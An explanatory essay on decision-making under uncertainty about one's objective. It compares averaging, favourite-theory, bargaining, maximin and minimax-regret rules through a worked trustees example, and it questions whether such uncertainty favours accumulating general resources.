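# Robust policies under uncertain utility functions, and whether hedging favours general resources

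## What it means to be uncertain about the objective

Decision theory is the study of how an agent (a person, firm, government or machine) should choose given what it wants and believes. In most textbook problems, the agent knows what it wants and is uncertain only about the facts. A farmer, for example, wants a good harvest but does not know whether it will rain. Under objective uncertainty, the agent does not know what it should be trying to promote. A government may know exactly what a carbon tax would do but not how much weight future generations deserve relative to people alive now. An executor may not know which of two readings of a will to follow.

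An agent that is uncertain about its objective can commit to one candidate and ignore the rest, maximise some average of them, look for a robust policy that does tolerably whichever objective is right, or put off the choice until it knows more. It hedges when it gives up some value under the likeliest objective to gain value under others. The common argument that hedging favours general resources is plausible but weaker than it looks, partly because it mixes several kinds of ignorance. According to this argument, an agent unsure of its objective should gather or keep money because money is useful for nearly anything.

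### Utility functions, lotteries and policies

An objective is a thing to promote. A utility function represents it by assigning a number to every outcome, with higher numbers for better outcomes, where an outcome includes everything about how matters end up that bears on the objective. Few choices lead to one outcome for certain, so the theory also needs lotteries. A lottery is a probability distribution over outcomes, such as a ticket with a 50 per cent chance of paying $100, a 30 per cent chance of paying $300 and a 20 per cent chance of paying $200, an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022). Its expected utility is the sum of the utilities of the outcomes, each multiplied by its probability:

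EU(L) = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … + pₙu(xₙ)

If utility equals dollars, the ticket has an expected utility of 50 + 90 + 40 = 180, and an agent who maximises expected utility will choose it over a certain $175. Suppose instead that utility equals the square root of the dollars, so that each extra dollar matters less than the one before. The ticket then has an expected utility of about 13.02 and the certain $175 has a utility of about 13.23, so the agent chooses the $175. Both agents accept the same probabilities and choose differently only because their utility functions differ.

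Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, represents a sequence of decisions as a tree, with some nodes where the agent chooses and others where chance decides. A strategy, which computer scientists usually call a policy, specifies what the agent will do at every one of its own nodes, and it may include randomising. A tree and a policy together fix a lottery over final outcomes, so choosing a policy amounts to choosing a lottery. For example, "Wait for the forecast, then sail if it is good and stay in port if it is bad" is a single policy, and its value depends on the later steps as well as the first.

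### The zero point and the unit are arbitrary

The numbers in a utility function come from preferences. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in 1944 that if an agent's preferences among lotteries meet four conditions, there is a utility function whose expected value ranks lotteries just as the agent does. The first two are that the agent can rank any two lotteries or call them equal (completeness) and that its rankings contain no cycles (transitivity). The third is that when one lottery ranks between two others, some mixture of the better and the worse is exactly as good to the agent as the middle one (continuity). The fourth is that mixing each of two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportions, never changes which of the two the agent prefers (independence).

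Many utility functions represent the same preferences. Multiplying every utility by a positive number k and adding any constant c changes the expected utility of every lottery from EU to k·EU + c, which leaves their order the same. Temperature works the same way, since Celsius becomes Fahrenheit when multiplied by 9/5 and increased by 32. The ratio between differences stays the same. The step from 10 to 20 degrees Celsius is twice the step from 20 to 25, and it is still twice as large in Fahrenheit (18 degrees against 9). But 20 degrees Celsius is not "twice as hot" as 10, because the same two temperatures in Fahrenheit are 68 and 50.

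The economist Train writes in *Discrete Choice Methods with Simulation* that utility "has no natural level or scale". This does no harm with a single objective, but two candidate objectives raise the problem of comparing scales, because the claim that 10 units under one are worth as much as 10 under the other needs further justification.

### Not knowing the facts and not knowing the objective

A cook deciding whether to add one more egg to an omelette faces uncertainty about facts if they don't know whether the egg is rotten. The cook still knows that a large omelette is better than a small one and that a ruined one is worst.

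*Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, 2020) opens with the case of Alice, who has £20. She can eat at a pleasant restaurant or pay for four bed nets that would protect eight children against malaria for two years. Even if she knows every relevant fact about what the money would do, she may not know whether she is obliged to give it away, because she does not know how strong her duties to distant strangers are. The case suggests a simple test for uncertainty about the objective: it is whatever doubt about a choice would remain if we knew all the facts about what each option would bring about.

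Operations researchers draw a similar distinction between what *Multistage Utility Preference Robust Optimization* (2021) calls "belief and taste". They represent doubt about belief with a set of possible probability distributions, and doubt about taste with a set of possible utility functions. *Maximum Utility Split Method for Utility Preference Elicitation* (2026) uses the field's usual name for the latter, "ambiguity set"; "uncertainty set" is a plainer term. Analysts build such a set by elimination, for example by starting with every utility function that rises with money and removing any that conflicts with a choice the person has made. If someone chooses the ticket above over a guaranteed $175, that rules out the square-root function but not the straight-line one.

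An uncertainty set records which objectives are still possible. Credences add how probable each one is, which an agent may not know. For example, an agent might have a credence of 0.6 that objective A is correct and 0.4 that B is. MacAskill and colleagues use exact credences for convenience, but they believe their conclusions would hold for imprecise ones too. In some cases a credence hardly makes sense. *Preference Elicitation and Robust Optimization with Multi-Attribute Quasi-Concave Choice Functions* (2018) points out that a set of utility functions can also arise when several stakeholders fail to reach a consensus. If a board is split between two aims, there may be no fact about which is correct, and a weight of 0.6 on one of them is then a share of influence rather than a probability.

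The two kinds of uncertainty are not completely distinct. One can always treat "A is the correct objective" as another unknown fact about the world and assign it a probability. This is legitimate and useful for calculation, but it does not remove the difficulties. When only the facts are uncertain, the same utility function scores the result in every possible state of the world, whereas when the objective is uncertain, the utility function changes from one state to the next, and the probabilities do not determine how to compare scores from different functions.

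### Who is ignorant of what

People use the language of unknown utility functions for three quite different situations, and a result about one need not carry over to another.

An agent may be unsure of its own objective, as Alice is. MacAskill and colleagues give the standard set-up, in which a decision-maker faces a set of options, which may be single acts or whole plans, and has some credence in each of several moral theories that rank them. Catholic theologians debated this problem from the sixteenth century onwards, asking what to do when moral authorities disagreed.

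It is unclear whether such uncertainty is possible. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some decision theorists, known as constructivists, hold that an agent's preferences alone define its utility function. On that view an agent can be undecided, in the sense that its preferences have gaps, but it is hard to see how it could have a complete set of preferences and still wonder whether they are the right ones. Alice's question makes sense only if something besides her present preferences can make an objective correct. Moral truth could do this, and perhaps so could the judgement she would reach after more thought, but in neither case does anyone else already have the answer.

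By contrast, an agent that serves someone else may know that person's preferences only roughly. *Constraint-based Optimization and Utility Elicitation using the Minimax Decision Criterion* (Boutilier, Patrascu and colleagues, 2006) studies software in this position that recommends a product configuration to a user. The user has a utility function but may lack the ability or patience to spell it out, so the software works with upper and lower bounds on the utilities and asks questions to tighten them. A good decision often requires only a fraction of the utility function. For instance, preferences among configurations that nobody can build do not matter.

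Recent work on artificial assistants has the same structure. In an assistance game, as *AssistanceZero* (2025) defines it, a human and an assistant act to maximise one shared reward, but the assistant cannot observe the parameters that determine it. The paper's test environment allows about 10⁴⁰⁰ possibilities. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) uses credences rather than the bounds that Boutilier and colleagues use. Its assistant keeps a short list of hypotheses about what the user wants, weights each one, and asks a question only if the likely improvement in the result outweighs the burden of asking. On a household-planning benchmark, with a language model playing the user, it satisfied 56 to 59 per cent of preferences. A model trained to ask clarifying questions satisfied 44 per cent and asked about five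 times as many questions. Results like these depend on having someone who can answer, and Alice has no such person.

In the remaining situation, the agent knows its objective but an observer does not. Economists who study consumer choice routinely work with this case. In Train's basic model, a person's choice is completely determined by factors the researcher can observe and factors the researcher cannot, so it looks random only to the researcher. Suppose a person buys a new product whenever its net benefit is positive, and the benefit is an observed part v plus an unobserved part. Under the usual assumption that the unobserved part follows a logistic distribution, the probability of a purchase is eᵛ/(1 + eᵛ), which is about 0.6 when v = 0.4. This probability describes the researcher's uncertainty. Each person knows whether the net benefit is positive and decides accordingly, without hedging.

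Tarsney uses the same device to ask what an artificial agent would do if we knew nothing about its final goals. The model represents the observer's ignorance by drawing the agent's utility function at random, from a distribution that favours no outcome over any other. The agent maximises one utility function and is certain that this function will not change. If most agents drawn this way would choose to acquire money, that is a prediction about agents that have different goals and know what they are. It does not yet give an agent that is unsure of its own goal a reason to acquire money.

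### The trustees

Suppose a founder left trustees one unit of money for a single purpose, but the deed is ambiguous between purposes A and B. The trustees have credence 0.6 that the founder meant A and 0.4 that the founder meant B. Money spent on the intended purpose produces value in proportion to the amount, with the whole unit producing 10. Money spent on the other purpose produces nothing.

The trustees can also hold the money. There is a probability q that a letter showing which purpose the founder had in mind will turn up before they have to spend the money. Assume the letter is reliable and equally likely to appear whichever purpose the founder had in mind. Holding the money reduces what it achieves by a fifth, so the whole unit later achieves 8 instead of 10, and an even split achieves 4 instead of 5.

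"Hold" doesn't specify what the trustees will do if no letter comes, so it is not yet a policy. Completing it in the three obvious ways gives six policies in all. The table shows each policy's expected value under each of the two possible objectives.

| Policy | If the founder meant A | If the founder meant B |
|---|---|---|
| All to A now | 10 | 0 |
| All to B now | 0 | 10 |
| Even split now | 5 | 5 |
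| Hold; follow the letter, or give all to A if none comes | 8 | 8q |
| Hold; follow the letter, or give all to B if none comes | 8q | 8 |
| Hold; follow the letter, or split evenly if none comes | 4 + 4q | 4 + 4q |

In the fourth row, if the founder meant A, the money reaches A with or without a letter and achieves 8. If the founder meant B, the money reaches B only when the letter appears, which gives 8 with probability q and nothing otherwise. In the last row, the trustees achieve 8 with a letter and 4 without one, so the expected result is 8q + 4(1 − q) = 4 + 4q. With an even chance of a letter, the three holding policies yield (8, 4), (4, 8) and (6, 6).

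The trustees serve someone else's objective and may still find out what it was. Even with the same payoffs, the problem would change if someone else were uncertain, or if the trustees were uncertain about their own objective. A living founder who knew the purpose was A would have no reason to hold any money back, because 10 now is better than 8 later. An outsider with the trustees' credences would assign probability 0.6 to the founder giving everything to A, 0.4 to the founder giving everything to B, and zero to a split. If the money were the trustees' own and they could not decide which purpose deserved it, there would be no letter to wait for, and q would have to stand for the chance that further thought settles the question.

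The table alone doesn't settle whether the trustees should commit, split or hold, because no policy has the highest figure in both columns for every value of q, and the table doesn't include the credence of 0.6. The choice depends on q, on what the trustees lose by waiting, on whether a rule for combining the columns should use the credences or only the worst cases, and on whether 10 under A is worth as much as 10 under B. Holding also keeps the trustees' wealth in money, a general resource, so we can use the same figures to test whether doubt about the objective is a reason to prefer such a resource, or whether the only reason is the chance of a letter.

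## Committing to one objective or maximising the average

Suppose the trustees learn that the founder left no letter. They still have credence 0.6 in purpose A and 0.4 in purpose B, and they will never find out which is correct. They could act as if they were sure of A, the more likely purpose. Or they could score each policy under both purposes, weight the scores by their credences, and choose the policy with the highest total.

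Moral philosophers have studied both rules for cases where the objectives are rival moral theories. The first, which Edward Gracely proposed in 1996, is now called My Favourite Theory. It holds that an option is appropriate if and only if the theory in which the agent has most credence permits it. The second is to maximise expected choiceworthiness, where an option's choiceworthiness under a theory is the strength of the reasons for choosing it if that theory is true. MacAskill and Ord defend this rule in *Why Maximize Expected Choice-Worthiness?* (2018) for cases where these strengths can be compared across theories.

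With no chance of a letter, the trustees' six policies score as follows.

| Policy | If the founder meant A | If the founder meant B | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All to A now | 10 | 0 | 6 |
| Even split now | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Hold, then all to A | 8 | 0 | 4.8 |
| All to B now | 0 | 10 | 4 |
| Hold, then split evenly | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Hold, then all to B | 0 | 8 | 3.2 |

Both rules lead the trustees to give everything to A. Holding the money loses a fifth of its value and gains nothing, so uncertainty that will never be resolved gives them no reason to keep their wealth in a general resource.

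The rules agree here only because the stakes are the same in both columns. If spending the whole unit on B would produce 20 when the founder meant B, that choice would have an expected value of 8, and trustees who maximise the average would switch to it. They would do so at any figure above 15, whereas trustees who follow My Favourite Theory would stay with A however high the figure rose.

### The average is a single objective too

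An agent that maximises the average of several objectives, and cannot learn anything about which one is correct, behaves exactly like an agent with a single objective.

To see why, let the candidate utility functions be u₁, …, uₙ, with credences p₁, …, pₙ, and let π(x) be the probability that policy π leads to outcome x. The averaging agent weights the policy's expected utility under each objective by the credence in that objective:

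V(π) = Σᵢ pᵢ [Σₓ π(x)uᵢ(x)] = Σₓ π(x) [Σᵢ pᵢuᵢ(x)] = Σₓ π(x)ū(x)

The middle step only changes the order of addition. The last expression is the expected utility of π under ū, the mean utility function, which gives each outcome its credence-weighted average utility. So the agent can compute ū first, discard the separate objectives, and maximise ū from then on.

For the trustees, ū is 6 if the whole unit goes to A and 4 if it all goes to B. They therefore act as if their founder had definitely wanted both purposes served and cared 1.5 times as much about A as about B. If they give a share x to A, they score 6x + 4(1 − x) = 4 + 2x, which is highest at x = 1, when A gets everything. Nobody could tell from their choices whether they were unsure of one purpose or sure of a composite one. So if such an agent gathers money, the reason must be the shape of ū and what money can buy, because uncertainty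 about the objective adds no further motive.

The proof assumes that π(x) is the same whichever objective is correct. A letter makes that assumption false, because where the money ends up then depends on what the founder meant. An agent that learns can still maximise the mean utility function at every step, but that function changes with the agent's credences.

The proof also relies on expected utility being linear in probabilities. MacAskill and Ord are open to a risk-weighted rule, provided the agent also uses it for factual uncertainty. Such a rule can give bad outcomes more weight than their probability, and under it the order of addition matters, so the result fails. The result also fails if a candidate theory ranks lotteries by their worst outcome, since that theory has no expected utilities to average.

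Infinite values cause more trouble. In an example from MacAskill and Ord, Doug can save ten lives by telling a lie. He has credence 0.99 in utilitarianism, on which lying scores 9.9 and not lying scores 0, and credence 0.01 in an absolutist theory on which lying is infinitely bad. The average for lying is minus infinity, and would be even if his credence in the absolutist theory were much smaller. But Doug should also have some credence in a theory on which letting the ten die is infinitely bad, so the average cannot rank his options. MacAskill and Ord reply that the same problem arises with factual uncertainty, such as uncertainty about whether going to church leads to an infinitely good heaven. That seems right as a defence of treating moral and factual uncertainty alike, but Doug still has no way to rank his options.

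Giving each option a single score may also lose information that matters in a moral theory. Suppose you could stop a runaway trolley from killing five strangers by sacrificing your legs. Common-sense morality permits you either to make the sacrifice or to refuse. Kaczmarek and Lloyd, in *Moral Uncertainty, Pure Justifiers, and Agent-Centred Options*, object that averaging makes only one of these choices appropriate unless their scores tie, even for someone confident in common-sense morality. They propose giving each reason two scores, one for how strongly it requires an act and one for how strongly it justifies the act.

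### Diminishing returns are enough to make an averager diversify

So far the trustees have committed to A because each pound given to a purpose does as much good as the last. Suppose instead that a share x produces 10√x when it goes to the intended purpose. A quarter of the money now achieves half of what the whole would. If a share x goes to A and the rest to B, the expected value is

0.6 × 10√x + 0.4 × 10√(1 − x) = 6√x + 4√(1 − x)

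At the best split, moving a little money either way gains nothing, so 3/√x = 2/√(1 − x). Solving gives x = 9/13, which means about 69 per cent of the money goes to A. This split scores √52, or about 7.21, while giving everything to A scores 6.

This is hedging in the full sense, since the plan achieves 8.32 instead of 10 if the founder meant A, and 5.55 instead of nothing if the founder meant B. Yet the trustees are still maximising a plain average, with no aversion to risk and no special regard for the worst case. They diversify because a third of the money does a lot for B when B has nothing, but adds little to A when A already has the other two thirds. They would divide the money the same way if they knew the founder wanted both purposes.

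Whether to spread money across causes therefore depends a good deal on the size of the fund relative to its purposes. A donor with £100 hardly changes how much the next pound can do for malaria or for a museum, so returns are nearly constant over the whole budget and the donor maximises the average by giving it all to one cause. A foundation with billions can exhaust the best opportunities in a field, so it has a reason to fund several.

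Diversifying also does not mean keeping money. If the trustees held the fund and divided it in the same proportions later, they would score 5.77, a fifth less than if they divided it now.

### Why following the favourite looks reckless

My Favourite Theory is attractive because it is simple and resembles what people do when they call themselves Kantians or utilitarians and act accordingly. It also never requires comparing a unit of value under one theory with a unit under another, which is partly why Johan Gustafsson and Olle Torpman defended a version of it in 2014.

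Some problems are easy to repair. If the favourite theory permits two options and the second favourite forbids one of them, the simple rule allows either, even though only one risks wrongdoing. Gustafsson and Torpman let the next most credible theory break such ties.

Deciding what counts as one theory is harder. Suppose the trustees notice that "purpose A" covers two readings of the deed, which differ only in what should happen to any money left after a century. Each reading has credence 0.3. B is now the favourite at 0.4, so the rule moves the entire fund to B, although the trustees have learned nothing relevant to where it should go. The average does not change, because 0.3 × 10 + 0.3 × 10 is still 6.

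Gustafsson and Torpman proposed counting two theories as one only if the agent is certain never to face a choice on which they differ. MacAskill and Ord reply with the example of Tracy, who has credence 0.02 in utilitarianism and 0.98 in prioritarianism, the view that benefits matter more when they go to the worse off. She is unsure how much more, so her 0.98 is spread over 98 versions of prioritarianism with 0.01 each. These versions agree about her current choice but differ in a few rare cases, so they count as separate theories. Utilitarianism is then the single theory in which she has the most credence, so the rule requires her to do what she is 98 per cent sure is wrong.

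Gustafsson later replied that this objection relies on one of two assumptions. The first is that we should do whatever is most likely to be right, a rule known as My Favourite Option. Under this rule, an agent with nearly equal credence in three theories may swap A for B, B for C and C for A′, because two of the three theories favour each swap, and end up with something that all three rank below A. The second is that the 98 versions belong together, in which case there is a principled way to group theories and defenders of My Favourite Theory can use it.

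I doubt these are the only options, because averaging also explains Tracy's case. Each version of prioritarianism contributes its own 1 per cent, and utilitarianism prevails only if its stakes are more than 49 times as high. But this explanation requires comparing stakes, which Gustafsson and Torpman hoped to avoid.

MacAskill and Ord's other main case shows what can be lost by refusing to compare. Susan, a doctor, has one vial of a drug and two dying patients, a woman, Anne, and a chimpanzee, Charlotte. Giving the whole vial to one patient would bring Anne to a welfare of 50 or Charlotte to 100, while splitting it equally would bring both to 49. Susan thinks it equally likely that a chimpanzee's welfare counts for nothing and that it counts as much as a human's.

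| Choice | If only Anne's welfare counts | If both count equally | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| All to Anne | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Split the drug | 49 | 98 | 73.5 |
| All to Charlotte | 0 | 100 | 50 |

Susan knows that splitting is slightly wrong on both views, but it is still plainly the sensible choice. No rule that always picks some theory's top option can recommend it, and that includes every version of My Favourite Theory. Susan's two views also agree about the value of Anne's welfare, which gives them a natural common unit. A defender of My Favourite Theory who rejects every comparison between theories has to reject even this one.

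### Gustafsson's second thoughts

The most damaging argument against My Favourite Theory requires no such comparisons, and it comes from a former defender of the rule. In *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*, Gustafsson (2022) imagines an agent with credence 0.5 in each of two theories who is about to read a new argument. The argument is equally likely to support either theory, and will raise the agent's credence in the one it supports to, say, 0.6. The agent will then choose between following the new favourite and taking a compromise.

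| Situation and choice | Value if T₁ is correct | Value if T₂ is correct |
|---|---|---|
| News supports T₁: follow T₁ | 5 | 1 |
| News supports T₁: compromise | 4 | 4 |
| News supports T₂: follow T₂ | 1 | 5 |
| News supports T₂: compromise | 4 | 4 |

Under My Favourite Theory, the agent follows the favourite in both situations. Because the news is evidence, it has a 0.6 chance of supporting T₁ if T₁ is correct. Before the news arrives, the plan's expected value under T₁ is therefore 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1 = 3.4, while always compromising is worth 4. By symmetry, the figures are the same if T₂ is correct. So whichever theory is correct, following the favourite has a lower expected value than always compromising. Each comparison is between two plans under the same theory, so we don't need to know how a unit of T₁ compares with a unit of T₂.

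The stakes here depend on what the agent learns, which may seem contrived. In a longer example from Gustafsson, a separate random event sets the stakes, and the plan of following the favourite theory is again worse under both theories. The agent could avoid this by choosing a plan at the start and sticking to it, but would then have to ignore the new argument when it came, and it is hard to see why a choice made at the start should bind all later ones.

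The same problem affects other rules that avoid comparing theories by content, including My Favourite Option and rules that rescale each theory for each new set of options. Gustafsson argues that this is because, without comparisons, an agent making a choice knows only that two theories disagree and that one is more credible, which seems to leave no reason to do anything except follow the more credible one.

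Averaging avoids this problem as long as the agent keeps the same exchange rate between the theories throughout. If a plan is better under every theory, it is better in any weighted sum of them with positive weights. The argument therefore supports averaging at some fixed rate, but not any particular rate. Gustafsson concludes that averaging may be the best available rule even if its exchange rates are arbitrary.

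### Do the averages mean anything?

MacAskill and Ord's positive case for averaging is an analogy. We already use expected utility for uncertainty about facts, and it would be odd to change methods because the uncertain proposition is moral. The analogy holds even though moral truths, if there are any, could not have been otherwise. The same is true of the thousandth digit of π, yet someone who has not worked it out should pay up to $1 for a bet that pays $10 if it is a 7.

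The bet pays in dollars whichever digit turns up, and critics attack the analogy on this point. Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025) point out in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining* that moral theories seldom share a scale in this way. They see this as a reason to take alternatives to averaging seriously, but not as a decisive objection to averaging.

*Against Moral Hedging* (Nissan-Rozen, 2015) offers a counterexample both to maximising expected moral value and to a wider family of rules. It argues that all of these rules falsely assume that comparisons of moral value between theories are meaningful. If that is right, theories cannot be weighed by both their probability and their stakes, which philosophers call "moral hedging", because their stakes cannot be compared.

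As a claim about all theories, this is too strong. MacAskill and Ord compare utilitarianism with a theory that is identical except that Richard Nixon's welfare counts for nothing. Everyone else's welfare has the same value in both theories, so a unit of it provides a common measure. Susan's two views are related in the same way. A defender of hedging needs only some cases like these to show that hedging makes sense, and in *Rationality and Moral Risk*, Tarsney (2017) claims only that agents must sometimes hedge. Tarsney argues that practical rationality depends on an agent's beliefs about the value of the options, which can include doubts about which moral theory is true. Any basis for comparing theories should come from the content of those theories.

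Sometimes there is no such basis. MacAskill and Ord concede that there may be no plausible way to compare total utilitarianism, which adds up everyone's welfare, with average utilitarianism, which divides that sum by the number of people. They limit their rule to cases where a comparison exists.

Gustafsson raises a further difficulty that I find hard to answer. If there is a universal scale of moral value, then there are many versions of utilitarianism that rank everything the same way but differ in how much value they assign, so that one assigns twice as much to everything as another. No known argument for utilitarianism favours one version over another, yet the weight utilitarianism gets in the average depends on how an agent divides its credence among them. A common scale would therefore replace an arbitrary exchange rate with an arbitrary division of credence.

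In practice, a rough comparison of the stakes on each view can be enough. MacAskill and Ord consider Peter Singer's view that failing to give to the very poor is as wrong as walking past a drowning child. If giving matters at least ten times as much on that view as keeping the money does on the rival view, a credence of 10 per cent in Singer's view is enough to favour giving. With a credence of 50 per cent, giving is better whether the ratio is 10 or 50, but with a credence of 3 per cent, it is better at 50 and not at 10.

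### Splitting by credence

Many people in the trustees' position would give 60 per cent to A and 40 per cent to B. The Happier Lives Institute's *The property rights approach to moral uncertainty* discusses a donor with the same credences, torn between global health and future generations, for whom this split has considerable intuitive appeal. Kaczmarek and colleagues call the rule Proportionality: if you have x per cent credence in a theory, use x per cent of your resources as it recommends. They observe that some large philanthropists appear to give this way. With constant returns, the trustees' split averages 0.6 × 6 + 0.4 × 4 = 5.2, against 6 for committing to A, so anyone who favours the split needs a reason other than maximising the average.

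Proportionality has obvious gaps as a general rule. Some actions cannot be divided, such as pushing a man in front of a trolley. Dividing resources can also make things worse, as Kaczmarek and colleagues show with two flooding mineshafts, one holding ten giraffes and the other twenty canaries. Fully blocking either shaft with bricks saves the animals in it and drowns the rest. Leaving both alone saves six giraffes and twelve canaries, while partly blocking both kills everything. Someone torn between a theory that favours the giraffes and one that favours the canaries should therefore not divide the bricks. Similarly, if a donor funds both fertility treatment and contraception to satisfy two opposed theories about creating people, the effects may cancel out. Spending the money on malaria nets would have been better according to both theories.

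In each case the theories would do better by striking a deal, so Kaczmarek and colleagues recommend deciding as if a representative of each theory were bargaining over the agent's resources. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, work out one version in detail, using a solution that the mathematician John Nash devised for bargaining between people. Take each theory's gain over a fallback, the result if no agreement is reached, and raise it to the power of the credence in that theory. The agent chooses whatever makes the product of these numbers largest. With a fallback of zero for both purposes, the trustees would maximise

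(10x)⁰·⁶ × (10(1 − x))⁰·⁴

which is largest at exactly x = 0.6. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt prove the general version for lotteries over two options: when the fallback gives each theory its worst available result, the chances match the credences.

The bargaining rule maximises a credence-weighted average of the logarithms of the gains, so each extra unit of gain under a theory counts for less than the one before. Diminishing returns are therefore built into the rule, whereas the averaging trustees would diversify only if they found diminishing returns in the world.

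The rule also needs no exchange rate. If we double every figure in the B column, every product grows by the same factor and the best split stays at 60/40, whereas trustees who average would move everything to B. This is a merit if the doubling reflects nothing real, but if B's stakes are twice as high, the bargaining trustees are ignoring something important. In practice, the two approaches can lead to very different spending. The Happier Lives Institute's *Wheeling and dealing* suggests that averaging tends to push donors towards longtermism, which gives priority to the far future, while bargaining would justify spreading money across worldviews.

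The choice of fallback can matter as much as an exchange rate would. Suppose that without a deal the trustees would hold the money and later give it all to A, which yields 8 if the founder meant A and 0 otherwise. The product becomes (10x − 8)⁰·⁶ × (10(1 − x))⁰·⁴, and maximising it raises A's share from 60 to 92 per cent. When two people fail to agree, some actual outcome follows, but there is no equivalent when the parties are theories in one person's head. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt discuss several candidates for the fallback and tentatively conclude that bargaining is inferior to at least one version of averaging.

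Gustafsson's example gives that conclusion some further support. Suppose the agent can use lotteries and bargains afresh after the news, with each theory's worst available result as the fallback. It will follow the favourite with probability 0.6 and compromise otherwise. Its expected value is then 3.64 under either theory, below the 4 from always compromising. Bargaining over the whole plan before the news would secure the 4 only if the agent kept to the bargain after its credences changed.

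## Maximin, minimax regret and satisficing across utility functions

Averaging and credence-weighted bargaining both use the trustees' credences of 0.6 and 0.4. Suppose the trustees have no good basis for those figures. They know only that the founder meant either A or B and that no letter will ever settle which. They then need a rule that uses the uncertainty set alone.

*Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques and colleagues, 2020) credits the two classic rules of this kind to Abraham Wald (maximin) and Leonard Savage (minimax regret), who published them around 1950. A third rule, robust satisficing, comes from analysts who advise on long-range policy problems such as climate change.

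### How each rule works

Write U for the uncertainty set and EUᵤ(π) for the expected utility of policy π under utility function u. Under maximin, the agent looks at the worst value each policy has anywhere in the set and chooses the policy for which this is highest:

maximise over π: min EUᵤ(π), with the minimum over every u in U

Minimax regret uses the shortfall from the best available policy under the same utility function:

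R(π, u) = max EUᵤ(π′) − EUᵤ(π), with the maximum over every available π′

Under minimax regret, the agent chooses the policy whose largest regret across U is smallest. Under robust satisficing, the agent sets a threshold t for what counts as good enough. A policy π is satisfactory under u if EUᵤ(π) is at least t, and the agent chooses one that is satisfactory under as much of U as possible.

Wald and Savage were concerned with uncertainty about facts, so their versions use a single utility function. The best-known modern version of maximin, which Gilboa and Schmeidler derived from conditions on preferences, also uses one utility function, but with a set of probability distributions. It values each act at its lowest expected utility across the set. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with an urn of 90 balls, of which 30 are red and the rest are black or yellow in unknown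 proportions. An agent who goes by the lowest expected utility would rather bet $100 on red than on black, because red has a one-in-three chance of winning and black might have none.

Maccheroni (2002), in *Maxmin under risk*, instead takes the probabilities as known and considers a set of utility functions. The agent values a lottery at its lowest expected utility across the set. It is pessimistic only about which utility function is correct, because it takes ordinary expectations over facts. *Maximum Utility Split Method for Utility Preference Elicitation* traces the version of maximin used in operations research back to this paper. Cerreia-Vioglio (2009), in *Maxmin Expected Utility on a Subjective State Space*, interprets closely related preferences as a lack of confidence in how to value outcomes, or in one's own future tastes.

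Minimax regret applies just as directly to uncertain utility functions. *Rethinking Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) defines it for a set of reward functions, which in machine learning score an artificial agent's behaviour.

A theoretical drawback of maximin is that it violates independence, the condition that mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery never changes their order. Giving everything to A or everything to B has a worst-case value of 0. If the trustees toss a coin to decide between the two, the expected value is 5 whichever purpose the founder meant. Under maximin, they are therefore indifferent between the two gifts but strictly prefer a coin toss to either. Nobody who maximises expected utility can have these preferences. Gilboa and Schmeidler keep only a weaker condition, which covers mixing with an act that is equally good in every state and so cannot hedge against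 anything.

### The trustees without credences

With no letter possible, the trustees' six policies look like this.

| Policy | If the founder meant A | If the founder meant B | Worst value | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All to A now | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| All to B now | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Even split now | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Hold, then all to A | 8 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Hold, then all to B | 0 | 8 | 0 | 10 |
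| Hold, then split evenly | 4 | 4 | 4 | 6 |

Maximin and minimax regret both select the even split. Its worst value is 5 and its largest regret is 5, while holding has a worst value of at most 4 and a largest regret of at least 6. The two rules agree because the best available value is 10 in both columns, which makes a policy's largest regret equal to 10 minus its worst value. Minimising the largest regret therefore also maximises the worst value.

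So the trustees hedge, but they do not keep the money. Whatever the figures, any division they might make after holding would do better under both objectives if they made it now. An agent therefore needs no theory of robustness to reject holding, only the principle that it should not choose a policy that is worse under every objective. Maximising the average across objectives also rules out holding. *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* (Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli, 2022) studies an artificial agent that will learn its true objective later, and proves that as the expected wait grows without limit, the agent cannot do better than maximise the average reward.

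Maximin and minimax regret give different splits when the stakes differ. Suppose, as before, that the whole unit would produce 20 if it went to B and the founder meant B. If a share x goes to A, the value is 10x if the founder meant A and 20(1 − x) if the founder meant B. Maximin makes the lower value as high as possible, which happens when the two are equal, at x = 2/3. The corresponding regrets are 10(1 − x) and 20x. Minimax regret makes the larger regret as small as possible, which happens when the two are equal, at x = 1/3.

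| Rule | Share to A when B can produce 10 | Share to A when B can produce 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Averaging, with credences 0.6 and 0.4 | 100% | 0% |
| Bargaining, with the same credences and a fallback of zero | 60% | 60% |
| Maximin | 50% | 67% |
| Minimax regret | 50% | 33% |

Under maximin the trustees move money towards A, because each pound now achieves less under A and more pounds are needed to reach the same level. Under minimax regret they move it towards B, because they have more to lose there. Both answers depend on the assumption that 20 units under B are really twice 10 units under A.

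### A maximin policy also maximises an average

A theorem that John von Neumann proved in 1928 shows that maximin is closer to pursuing a single objective than it seems.

Imagine that an opponent chooses weights w for the utility functions in U, adding up to 1, and that the agent's score is the weighted average of its expected utilities. If the opponent moves second, it will put all the weight on the utility function under which the agent's policy does worst, so the agent's best score is its maximin value. If the opponent moves first, the agent can simply maximise the average for the weights it sees. Moving second can only help the agent. According to the minimax theorem, if the set is finite and the agent can randomise freely among a finite number of policies, moving second makes no difference:

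max over π of [min over w of Σ wᵤEUᵤ(π)] = min over w of [max over π of Σ wᵤEUᵤ(π)]

In the original case, with 10 at stake in both columns, suppose the opponent puts weight w on A. The trustees' best reply scores 10w or 10(1 − w), whichever is larger. The opponent can reduce this to 5 at lowest, by choosing w = 1/2. The even split guarantees 5, so the most the trustees can guarantee equals the least the opponent can hold them to, and the even split is a best reply to weights of one half each.

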